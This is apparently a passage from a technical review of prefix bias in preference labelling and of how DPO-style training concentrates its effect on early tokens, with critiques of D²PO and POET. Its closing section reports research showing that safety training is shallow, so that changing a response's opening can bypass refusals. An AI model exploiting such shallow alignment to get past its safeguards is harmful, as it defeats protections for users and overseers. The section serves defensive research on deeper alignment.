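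$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $X$ is the text, and $\mathcal V$ is a family of predictors, such as all the models that fine-tuning a particular language model could produce. $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the true label after seeing the text, and $f[\varnothing](Y)$ is the probability it assigns after seeing an empty input. The symbol $\inf$ means that the value comes from the best predictor in the family. In practice, the auditor fine-tunes one model with the text and one without it, then compares them on new examples.

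If the two responses appear in random order, both labels are equally likely without the text, so $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is 1 bit. A predictor that is right 70% of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of 70%, reduces the uncertainty to about 0.88 bits. The text then contains about 0.12 bits of usable information about the label.

The measure has a conditional version, which is particularly useful here. If $O$ is the opening and $C$ the continuation, the information that the continuation adds to the opening is

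$$I_{\mathcal V}(C \to Y \mid O) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid O) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid O, C)$$

and swapping $O$ and $C$ gives the information that the opening adds to the continuation. Suppose the continuation adds almost nothing once a model has the opening, while the opening adds a lot to the continuation. The labels would then follow the openings closely, and the auditor would have good reason to go on to the later steps.

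In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) ran tests of this kind on preference data, but for response length instead of openings. Using T5-base, a small model, they found that the SHP comments contained 0.117 bits of usable information about the label. The difference in length alone contained 0.066 bits, and the text added 0.069 bits to that. In the helpfulness part of HH, length contained 0.037 bits and the text added 0.079. To test SHP without any difference in length, they repeated the shorter comment until it matched the longer one, which left 0.031 bits. Repeated text is strange to read, so that figure may be too low. The same tests would work with the first 50 tokens in place of length.

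As in the truncation tests, the results depend heavily on the model. Truncating a text can even increase its usable information by making the signal easier to find, which may partly explain why some reward models did as well with half of each response. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that overfitting reduced usable information well before it lowered accuracy much, so an auditor should stop training early.

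### Step 2: estimate a weight for each segment

The next step is to estimate how much each part of a response affects the rater's choice. Neuroscientists use a similar method to study how people combine evidence over time. Keung, Hagen and Wilson (2020), in *A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence*, played 133 people a series of 20 clicks in one second, each in the left or right ear, and asked which side had more. They used logistic regression to estimate how much weight each click had in people's answers. Every click counts equally towards the right answer, so the weights should have been equal.

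Only 12% of the people weighted the clicks about equally, while 31% gave more weight to the early clicks, 4% to the late ones, and 53% to the middle. Keung and colleagues attribute about 27% of all errors to uneven weighting. Clicks are much simpler than paragraphs, so these percentages probably don't apply to annotators, but the same method can be used to test them.

For preference data, an auditor would divide each response into segments, such as the first sentence and the rest, and score the quality of each. The model is

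$$\operatorname{logit} P(A \succ B) = b + \sum_s w_s\, g_s$$

where $\operatorname{logit} P$ is $\log[P/(1-P)]$, $g_s$ is the score of A's segment $s$ minus the score of B's, $w_s$ is the weight of that segment, and $b$ allows for a preference for the response shown on one side. With two segments and no side preference, this is the toy model from the first section, except that the weights now come from data.

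Suppose the fitted weights are 1.4 for the opening and 0.6 for the continuation. Response A's opening scores 1 point higher than B's, and its continuation scores 1 point lower. The weighted sum is $1.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (-1) = 0.8$, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A with probability $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%. With equal weights, it would predict 50%.

Researchers have fitted models of this form to preferences, using features instead of segments. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 15,000 comparisons from HH and 24 features scored by GPT-4. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) also fitted a logistic regression to differences in feature scores from a language model. *DSArena* (2026) applied the approach to 2,038 comparisons of data analyses by AI agents, included a term for the position of each analysis, and used resampling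 to estimate the uncertainty of the weights. An audit of openings should do both and also include the difference in length as a variable.

Scoring segments separately is difficult because a continuation may make no sense without its opening, but a scorer who reads the opening first may let it affect the score for the rest. One compromise is to show each scorer the whole response but ask about only one marked segment, and have different people score the others. Language models are cheaper than human scorers, but position affects their judgments too. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that models detected errors in financial documents best near the end, less well at the beginning and worst in the middle. If a model does the scoring, each segment should therefore appear at the same place in the model's input.

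Errors in the scores can also look like bias. Suppose unbiased annotators give equal weight to the two segments, whose quality gaps correlate at 0.8. Suppose also that real differences in quality account for 90% of the variance in the opening scores but only 60% of the variance in the continuation scores, since longer text is harder to judge. The regression will then give the opening about 2.8 times the weight of the continuation, a larger ratio than in the 1.4 and 0.6 example.

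A second regression therefore gives the auditor a better baseline than equal weights. It uses the same pairs and scores, but new labels from people who have demonstrably read both responses to the end. Errors in the scores affect both regressions in much the same way. There is no evidence of overweighting if the new labels also give weights of 1.4 and 0.6, but there is if they give 1.2 and 1.0.

The ratio of the two weights matters more than their size, because careful annotators are probably more consistent, which makes all their weights larger. With 1,000 careful labels and gaps measured in standard deviations, each weight would have a standard error of roughly 0.1 if the gaps were independent and 0.15 if they correlated at 0.8. That is precise enough to detect only a large bias.

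If careful readers also interpret the continuation in light of the opening, both sets of labels will contain the same bias and the comparison will miss it. The pooled weights could also hide differences between annotators. An opening weight of 1.4 might mean that everyone slightly overweights openings, or that a few annotators read nothing else. If the dataset records who labelled each pair, fitting separate weights for the annotators who labelled the most pairs would help distinguish these cases.

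The weights alone also don't show why openings count for more. Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*, simulated judges who weight all evidence equally until they have enough to decide, then ignore the rest. When the experimenter controls how long the evidence lasts and doesn't know when the judge decided, the estimated weights fall over time, just as they would for a judge who gives late evidence less weight throughout. Either behavior in preference labeling would count as prefix bias if it gave the opening more influence than it deserved, but getting people to read to the end would help only with early decisions.

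### Step 3: swap openings and collect new labels

A regression can only find associations in existing responses, and a response with a good opening may also have other features that annotators liked. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning openings at random. Kumar and colleagues changed openings, but their judges were reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also focused on models, using pairs of responses that isolate one feature at a time, such as vagueness or jargon. Srikanth and Rudinger's work is closer to an experiment on human annotators in one respect, because a person who didn't know the intended answers relabelled every edited example.

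The proposed experiment takes two openings and two continuations for the same prompt and combines them in all four ways. Each annotator sees one of the four versions next to the same rival response. The experiment uses a rival because in the simpler design, where annotators compare two versions with the same continuation, only the openings differ, so even the most careful reader would have to choose based on them.

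The results fit a model with three effects:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{version beats rival}) = \mu + \tau o + \kappa c + \gamma\, o c$$

Here $o$ is ½ for the first opening and −½ for the second, and $c$ is defined the same way for the continuations. $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are the average effects of changing the opening and the continuation, respectively. $\gamma$ is the interaction, or how much the effect of the opening depends on which continuation follows. The constant $\mu$ reflects the rival's strength.

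If the two openings differ only in tone, a large $\tau$ is already a warning sign. If one opening is really better, $\tau$ should be above zero, and the experiment needs a comparison group of annotators who must read everything. Here are invented win rates for the two groups:

| Version | Ordinary annotators | Full readers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening 1, continuation 1 | 70% | 71% |
| Opening 1, continuation 2 | 50% | 43% |
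| Opening 2, continuation 1 | 60% | 67% |
| Opening 2, continuation 2 | 40% | 38% |

For the ordinary annotators, $\tau$ is about 0.42 and $\kappa$ about 0.83. For the full readers they are about 0.20 and 1.19. In the toy model, $\tau = w_o d_o$ and $\kappa = w_c d_c$, where $d_o$ and $d_c$ are the differences in quality between the two openings and between the two continuations. These differences are the same for both groups, so they cancel when one divides the groups' ratios:

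$$\frac{(\tau/\kappa)_{\text{ordinary}}}{(\tau/\kappa)_{\text{full}}} = \frac{(w_o/w_c)_{\text{ordinary}}}{(w_o/w_c)_{\text{full}}}$$

The result here is about 3, so if the full readers weight both parts equally, the ordinary annotators give the opening about three times as much weight as the continuation. The main advantage over step 2 is that nobody has to score segments. The calculation works best when the two openings differ clearly in quality and the interaction is small. If full readers barely distinguish the openings, the calculation divides by a number close to zero and becomes unreliable.

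The interaction between opening and continuation can also be informative. In the pair about US presidential elections, annotators who read the whole response should give more credit to the claim of having searched Google when the continuation is correct than when it is wrong. If ordinary annotators give it equal credit in both cases, they probably aren't checking the opening against the rest.

### Incoherent combinations and sample size

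Some combinations won't make sense. An opening that calls two medicines safe together can't lead into a list of the dangers of combining them. People who don't take part in the main experiment should check all four versions, and if one is incoherent, the auditor should drop the whole set. Dropping only the bad version would leave some openings with an easier mix of continuations than others. Dropping whole sets also removes many openings that commit to an answer, so the remaining ones will differ more in style than in substance, and the results may not apply to openings that give a direct answer.

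If the auditor swaps the openings of two existing responses, two of the four versions to be compared are originals and two are spliced. The test for an interaction between opening and continuation compares the originals with the spliced versions, so annotators who dislike clumsy joins will appear to show an interaction. Writing new openings that fit both continuations equally well would avoid this, because all four versions would then have a new join.

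Asking annotators for a first impression after the opening, and then for a final choice at the end, could create the bias that the experiment is supposed to measure. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* found that when people made a choice halfway through a task, they gave more weight to the evidence before it and less to the evidence after it.

Detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 55% takes about 3,100 independent judgments. Using two continuations per prompt doesn't increase that number, since every judgment contributes to the comparison of openings. If each person judges ten pairs and judgments by the same person correlate at 0.05, the usual correction multiplies the number by $1 + 9 \times 0.05 = 1.45$, giving about 4,500. A study with 400 prompts, four versions of each and three judgments per version would have 4,800. At the rate de Langis and colleagues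 paid, the annotators would cost $1,440, not counting platform fees or the work of writing the openings.

Detecting a 5-point difference in the opening's effect between the two continuations would take about 12,500 independent judgments, four times as many as detecting an average effect of that size. A 10-point difference would take only about 3,100. The same numbers apply to a difference in the opening's effect between ordinary annotators and full readers, if the groups are equal in size. A realistic first study could therefore find a strong bias, but a null result wouldn't rule out a mild one.

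### Step 4: repeat the tests on subsets

An average over a whole dataset can hide a strong bias in one kind of pair. For step 1, an auditor can look at subsets without training new models, by using the pointwise version of usable information. For a single text $x$ with label $y$, it is

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

where $g$ is the model trained without the text and $g'$ the one trained with it. It is positive if seeing the text made the true label more probable, and its average over a subset shows how much the text helped there. Values for single pairs are likely to be noisy. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that different models agreed well on which SNLI examples were hard, but agreed less on a dataset with less usable information, and preference datasets contain little of it.

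**Response length.** If annotators stop reading early, the opening's weight should increase with response length, and increase more in ordinary labels than in careful ones. The auditor should group pairs by the length of the shorter response, so that a large difference in length doesn't decide which group a pair is in.

In mathematics and code, the part that determines whether a response is correct often comes late, so careful readers should give the opening relatively little weight. A high opening weight in ordinary labels is therefore more suspicious for these tasks than for requests for a quick fact, where the first sentence may contain the whole answer.

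Most public preference datasets don't record reading time, but PreferRead, the mouse-tracking dataset by de Langis and colleagues, does. An auditor could compare how much the opening affects the preferences of people who read the end of both responses and people who didn't. Slow judgments may come from harder pairs, but comparing fast and slow readers of the same pair would reduce this problem. De Langis and colleagues excluded the 1.9% of trials in which someone read less than a tenth of the words, partly because some people may have clicked ahead by accident. An audit should analyse such trials separately, because any bias from early stopping should be strongest there.

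Reading habits can also change, so an audit of one labelling project may not apply to the next if the instructions or pay differ. In *Strategic and Dynamic Temporal Weighting for Perceptual Decisions in Humans and Macaques*, both species adjusted which moments they gave weight to, so early weighting doesn't seem to be a fixed trait.

When one response in a pair refuses and the other complies, the opening can strongly predict which one is preferred even if raters don't overweight it. An auditor should report these pairs separately from the rest. Their influence may be smaller than expected, since *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusal did little to distinguish preferred from rejected responses in its data. The most revealing cases are responses that change course, such as one that begins "I can't help with that" but then gives useful advice, because a rater who stopped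 reading early would misjudge them.

Subsets should be formed using only information that the auditor has without looking at the label. Separating the pairs that the opening-only model predicts correctly from those it gets wrong breaks this rule. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI in a similar way, and the best model they tested scored 93% on the easy examples and 73% on the hard ones. This split is misleading for measuring the weight of openings, because the opening-only model favours the losing response in every pair it gets wrong. Within that group, even annotators with a strong bias would seem to give openings little weight.

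Splitting 4,800 judgments in two by each of these four features would also leave 16 groups of about 300. A test on 300 judgments can reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more between two openings. It is better to examine one feature at a time and to choose the features before seeing any results, because at least one of 16 groups is likely to show a large effect by chance.

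## How preference training treats early tokens

Preference training changes how a model starts a response more than how it continues one. Labels that overweight openings could cause this, but so could unbiased labels, because a language model's first words strongly influence what it writes next. Some researchers therefore give early tokens extra weight in training. Others worry that training already improves little beyond the first few words.

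### Where the trained model differs from its reference model

The KL divergence can be measured at a single position. For position $t$ in a response it is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. It is zero if the two models give every token the same probability.

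Xuan Qi and colleagues, who also ran the truncation tests on reward models, compared a DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B with its reference model on 1,000 instructions. $D_t$ was high for the first tokens and much lower for later ones. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same decline in three open models, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo.

$D_t$ would tend to fall with position even if training changed the odds by the same factor everywhere, because models are usually less certain at the start of a response. For example, if training multiplies the odds of a favoured token by four, a token with a probability of 50% under the reference model rises to 80%, and $D_t$ is about 0.19. A token that starts at 99% rises to 99.7%, and $D_t$ is 0.004, about 48 times smaller. The slope therefore doesn't show that training pushed harder on early tokens.

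In another experiment, Xuan Qi and colleagues had the DPO model write the first $t$ tokens and the reference model write the rest. As a baseline, they blended the two models' probabilities at every position. Switching models after $t$ tokens gave a better trade-off between reward and total KL divergence than blending. The reference model could apparently produce a good continuation from a good opening that it wouldn't have generated itself.

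Using the DPO model only at positions where $D_t$ was above a threshold also beat blending. That rule ignores position, so the benefit may come from using the DPO model wherever the two models disagree most, which is mostly near the start. FsfairX, the reward model used to score the responses, may also overweight openings. The experiment also did not test the reverse condition, in which the reference model writes the opening and the DPO model continues.

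Xuan Qi and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by DPO on Skywork responses cut to different lengths. They tested the resulting models on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model, here GPT-4o, compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins after a statistical correction for response length.

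| Training data | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 21.45% | 22.37% |
| Full responses | 24.90% | 23.92% |
| First 50% | 25.19% | 24.15% |
| First 40% | 24.85% | 23.57% |
| First 33% | 23.51% | 23.43% |
| First 25% | 21.13% | 20.96% |

Training on the first half of each response worked about as well as training on the whole. The 0.29-point lead is much smaller than the standard error, which is roughly 1.5 points for a win rate near 25% on 805 instructions. When trained on only a quarter of each response, the model scored slightly below the untrained one. Reward models trained on a quarter of the text still performed well above chance, perhaps because they only had to rank existing responses, while a DPO model also has to write the later parts. Neither the DPO experiment nor the reward model experiment tested training on the last half.

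### Why unbiased labels can produce the same pattern

Models' token predictions become more certain as a response goes on. Shao and colleagues plotted the probability that models gave to each token in 1,000 samples and found that it rose with position, reaching about 0.9. Xiao and colleagues found much more uncertainty near the start of responses to UltraFeedback prompts.

Training produces only a small update for a token that the model already expects. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If a token in the training data has probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, which is 0.5 for a token at 50%, 0.1 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%.

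*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the gradient at later tokens in safety training. If, after some position, the model gives each next token in the training responses a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the gradient of the probabilities at those positions is less than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $C$ limits how quickly the logits can change with the model's parameters. The result applies at the start of training, both for DPO and for ordinary fine-tuning on example responses. It doesn't depend on how the labels were produced.

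But the assumption is much stronger than Lyu and colleagues' measurements support. On 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they describe values of around 0.5 as already high. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $C$, which holds for any softmax. The theorem plausibly explains the slope, but it can't be used to predict its steepness in ordinary text, where a response can continue in many more ways than a refusal can.

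*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds another structural reason. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that process them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while the last token contributes only to its own term.

In DPO, if both responses in a pair begin with "Sure, here is", those words have the same context and the same probabilities in both, so their contributions cancel exactly. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that the update comes only from the first token that differs and those after it. DPO therefore can't teach a model to use or avoid an opening pleasantry by comparing two responses that both begin with it.

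The most important reason is that early tokens influence the rest of the response. Even if a judge reads only the last line, training on that judge's rewards can mostly change the start of the response. Suppose a reference model opens its answer to a yes-or-no question with "Yes" or "No" equally often, and its closing recommendation matches the opening 95% of the time. The judge gives a reward of 2 if the closing recommendation is yes, and 0 otherwise.

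With $\beta = 1$, the formula for the best policy from the first section multiplies the probability of each response by $e^r$ and rescales. The policy then opens with "Yes" about 84% of the time:

$$\frac{0.95\,e^2 + 0.05}{(0.95\,e^2 + 0.05) + (0.05\,e^2 + 0.95)} \approx 0.84$$

The KL divergence is about 0.26 at the opening and averages 0.07 at the closing. Almost four fifths of the change is therefore in the opening word, which the judge never read, because changing the opening is the easiest way to change the ending. So the position of the change doesn't show which part of the response the judge relied on.

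### Giving early tokens more weight

DPO sums the log-probability ratios of all tokens with equal weight. In a 400-token response, the first 20 tokens make up only 5% of the terms, even though a bad choice there can spoil everything that follows. Shao and colleagues therefore propose D²PO, which gives each token less weight than the one before it.

Their derivation starts from the token-level formula in the first section and adds a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $r_t$ and $V_t$ as defined there, and positions counted from 0, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

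$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Multiplying each equation by $\gamma^t$ and adding them up makes the $V$ terms cancel between neighbouring positions, except for the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t = V_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

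$V_0$ depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses. What remains is the D²PO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}^2\text{PO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\gamma^t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid x, y_w^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t \mid x, y_w^{<t})} - \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\gamma^t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t \mid x, y_l^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t \mid x, y_l^{<t})}\right)$$

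where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the winner and the loser. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. The first $k$ tokens of a $T$-token response carry a share $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma^T)$ of the total weight. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the value Shao and colleagues favour, the first 50 tokens of a long response carry about 64% of the weight and the first 100 about 87%.

Putting the discounted total into the Bradley–Terry model is questionable. Taken literally, it assumes that whoever labelled the pair cared less about later tokens, with a reward at position 200 counting less than 2% as much as one at position 0. A judge like that would have severe prefix bias by the definition used here. Shao and colleagues justify the discount by the model's growing certainty, but this doesn't show that the judge cared less about later tokens. The case for D²PO therefore rests mainly on how well it works.

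They also derive a limit on how much worse the trained policy can be than the best one when later rewards count in full. Let $S = (1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$ be the sum of the weights over $H$ tokens, $R$ the largest possible reward for a token, and $E$ the average distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities. The limit is

$$2R\,\big(H - S + S^2E\big)$$

Discounting makes $S$ smaller, which reduces the accumulated error but neglects more of the later rewards. With $E$ held fixed, the limit is lowest at $S = 1/(2E)$. A $\gamma$ of 0.98, which makes $S$ about 50 in a long response, would therefore be ideal if $E$ were 0.01. If $E$ is below $1/(2H)$, the limit is lowest with no discount, so the paper's conclusion that some $\gamma$ below 1 must be best does not always hold.

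### What D²PO gains over DPO

In the main experiments, each model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM chose the best and worst as a training pair. Shao and colleagues evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical queries, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for both. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and raw win rates for Arena-Hard.

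| Model and benchmark | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D²PO, β = 0.1, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 47.6% | 49.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | 53.4% | 57.1% | 59.7% |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B, AlpacaEval 2 | 53.3% | 57.3% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 42.4% | 45.2% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Arena-Hard | 56.7% | 65.2% | 66.4% |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B, Arena-Hard | 59.0% | 63.6% | 62.3% |

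In the paper's headline results, D²PO beats DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ by 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard. But DPO did better with $\beta = 0.01$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. Compared with that version, D²PO scored 2.7 to 4.8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, it scored 2.1 and 1.2 points higher on two models and 1.3 points lower on the third.

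Some of the remaining gain may also come from a lower effective $\beta$. By default, Shao and colleagues start the decay at the beginning of the prompt, not the response. A prompt of $l$ tokens therefore multiplies every weight in the response by $\gamma^l$, which has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ by that factor. At $\gamma = 0.98$, a 114-token prompt turns a $\beta$ of 0.1 into 0.01. Starting the decay at the response still beat DPO, but the default did much better. Position therefore seems to matter somewhat, but these experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from favouring early tokens.

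A similar problem affects the test with $\gamma$ above 1, which gives later tokens more weight. At $\gamma = 1.01$, Llama 3's length-controlled win rate was 38.3%, compared with 47.6% for DPO. The win rates for Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo fell to about 48%, and Gemma 2's training collapsed at $\gamma = 1.02$. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that early tokens are crucial.

But a weight of $1.01^t$ reaches about 145 after 500 tokens, so this setting also greatly raises the effective $\beta$. A very high $\beta$ keeps a policy close to its reference model, which seems to have happened here, because all three scores were within two points of the untrained models' 40.1%, 47.2% and 47.7%. A fairer test would give the last token a weight of 1 and earlier tokens smaller weights.

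In the paper's human evaluation of D²PO against DPO, using Gemma 2, four people each judged 50 pairs of responses per benchmark for accuracy, completeness and relevance. On AlpacaEval 2, D²PO won 116 comparisons, tied 36 and lost 48. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate was $(116 + 18)/200 = 67\%$. On Arena-Hard, it won 107, tied 62 and lost 31, for a win rate of 69%. The paper's text gives the same two percentages but appears to swap the benchmarks.

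These results make it less likely that D²PO only exploits a quirk of GPT-4 Turbo, which strongly favoured affirmative openings in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. They don't rule out a bias that people share with the judge model. For example, a model trained to write better openings should do especially well with readers who skim.

Emphasising early tokens, as D²PO does, didn't make mathematics worse than ordinary DPO did, at least in Llama 3 and Gemma 2. If training neglected later tokens, mathematics should suffer, since the answer usually comes at the end. On the GSM8K word problems, Llama 3 scored 78.5% before this training, 72.0% after D²PO and 70.5% after DPO. Gemma 2 scored 88.9% after D²PO and 88.5% after DPO.

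Weighting tokens only by position also ignores what they mean. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to judge which response is better, then weights each token by how much attention it gets. In one model, the first token received 12.6% of the attention. But models tend to attend to the first token whatever it is, and manual inspection suggested that the initial tokens were mostly unimportant starting phrases, so Huang and colleagues reset the first token to an average weight. The highest weights went mostly to tokens such as "True", "No" and "doesn", which can occur anywhere, whereas D²PO gives its highest weight to the starting phrase.

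The tokens that matter also change during training. In *Se-DPO*, the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in training overlapped by only 56% with those late in training, and a fixed set of token weights cannot adjust to this change.

### Cutting both responses to the same length

Xiao and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2026) propose a simpler method, POET, which cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and then trains as usual. If the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 250, training uses the first 250 tokens of each.

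Their theorem says that comparing openings of equal length leads to the same best policy as comparing whole responses, provided that the comparison takes account of the future. An opening's value has to include the reward earned so far and the reward still to be expected:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k} r_t + V_{k+1} = V_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{k}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

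The right-hand side is the implicit reward of the opening plus a constant for the prompt, so ordinary DPO on the cut responses has the correct form. However, $V_{k+1}$ is the expected reward when the best policy finishes the response, while a real label depends on how the original writer finished it. A response with a good opening can still be labeled the loser because of an unlucky mistake later. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that POET works with ordinary labels.

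Xiao and colleagues trained four models with and without POET and used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Shao and colleagues. The table shows the change from DPO to DPO with POET.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 12.9% → 24.7% | 10.6% → 17.7% | 11.2% → 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 16.9% → 28.4% | 14.4% → 21.4% | 18.6% → 25.5% |
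| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% → 70.4% | 63.3% → 58.2% | 36.3% → 29.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 78.4% → 79.7% | 76.1% → 72.2% | 61.2% → 61.7% |

Mistral's gain of 11.8 points is impressive, as are the results for Llama 3 Base. For the two Instruct models, the length-controlled win rate rose while the raw rate fell. Xiao and colleagues attribute the fall to the judge's preference for long responses, since POET made these models' responses shorter. That may be right, but the evidence that POET helps these models then depends on the length correction being accurate. Llama 3 Instruct's drop of 7.2 points on Arena-Hard is also a concern.

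### Equal length or better openings

POET changes two things at once. It removes the ends of longer responses, and it gives both responses the same number of tokens. An ablation, in which Xiao and colleagues varied these separately on Mistral, shows that equal length is responsible for most of the gain with DPO. These are length-controlled win rates:

| Training | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept | 100% kept |
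|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, share of each response's own length | 14.1% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 12.9% |
| DPO, share of the shorter response's length | 23.5% | 24.9% | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| SimPO, share of each response's own length | 12.5% | 17.0% | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| SimPO, share of the shorter response's length | 19.9% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 24.2% |

Favouring openings was probably not the main reason for the gain, since training on only the first quarter of each response raised DPO's score by just 1.2 points. Making the lengths equal without any further cut raised it by 11.8 points.

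Length matters because DPO adds up a term for every token. Suppose training raises the log-probability ratio of every token by 0.01. A 300-token winner then gains 3.0 and a 200-token loser gains 2.0, before multiplying by $\beta$, so the winner's lead grows by 1.0 although none of its tokens improved more than the loser's. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this encourages models to write long responses even without length bias in the labels. Their method, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one has, and sums over only those. Unlike POET, it doesn't favour early tokens.

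This makes SamPO a useful control. On Mistral with DPO, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.4%, compared with 12.9% for DPO alone, 15.1% for D²PO and 24.7% for POET. SamPO achieved about four fifths of POET's gain over DPO without favoring openings. Its lead over DPO was much smaller in Shao and colleagues' experiments, at most 2.8 points with the original UltraFeedback responses, so the benefit of equal length seems to depend on the model and training settings.

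The results with SimPO are better evidence for favouring openings. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token, without a reference model, so it already corrects for length. Adding SamPO changed the score from 20.0% to 19.6%, while adding POET instead raised it to 24.2%. Equal length can't easily explain that difference. D²PO, which favours openings much more strongly, lowered the score to 12.5%.

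POET depends on truncated responses keeping the ranking of the full responses, as they did in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases in the tests covered earlier. With SimPO, POET gained 2.0 points where 98.5% of pairs kept their ranking and 2.9 points where 98.9% did, but lost 2.8 points where only 93.8% did. The POET paper concludes that the method works best on pairs with a clear difference in quality.

The trend rests on only three settings, and their other results don't fit it well. For UltraFeedback with a Mistral-based model, the ranking held in only 91.4% of cases, yet POET gained 4.2 points with SimPO. The 91.4% figure may be too low, because the model that completed the cut responses hadn't written the originals. Still, the share of rankings preserved doesn't yet reliably predict when POET will help.

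Xiao and colleagues also tested the openings directly. They had models trained with and without POET begin responses to 500 prompts, and a model without preference training completed each response. The openings from POET-trained models led to higher ArmoRM scores at every length tested.

### Safety training that is a few tokens deep

Research on safety training provided early evidence that training can mainly affect the opening of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Xiangyu Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families with versions that had no safety training. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed mostly at the first few tokens. A model could therefore refuse reliably when its response started in the usual way, but behave much like a model without safety training when the response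 started differently.

A refusal opening was enough to make even a model without safety training look safe. The model, Llama 2 7B, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had already learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing usually go on refusing.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training permits this shortcut, neither of which requires a judge who overweights openings. First, people who write example responses don't normally start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through, so the examples don't teach the model to change course. Second, reinforcement learning rewards the model for responses it writes itself, so once it almost always opens with a refusal, it rarely gets feedback on how it continues after other openings.

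They also tried training on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This increased the difference between the trained and untrained models at later positions and often made the trained model more robust. Lyu and colleagues similarly argue for teaching models to recover at any point in a response.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 averaged 9.0 after training in stages, compared with 3.3 after standard DPO. Shallow training is therefore not an unavoidable result of writing one token at a time. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harmful content became clearer further into a response, but they showed up mainly when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. This suggests that a model may recognise a problem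 without it affecting the next word.

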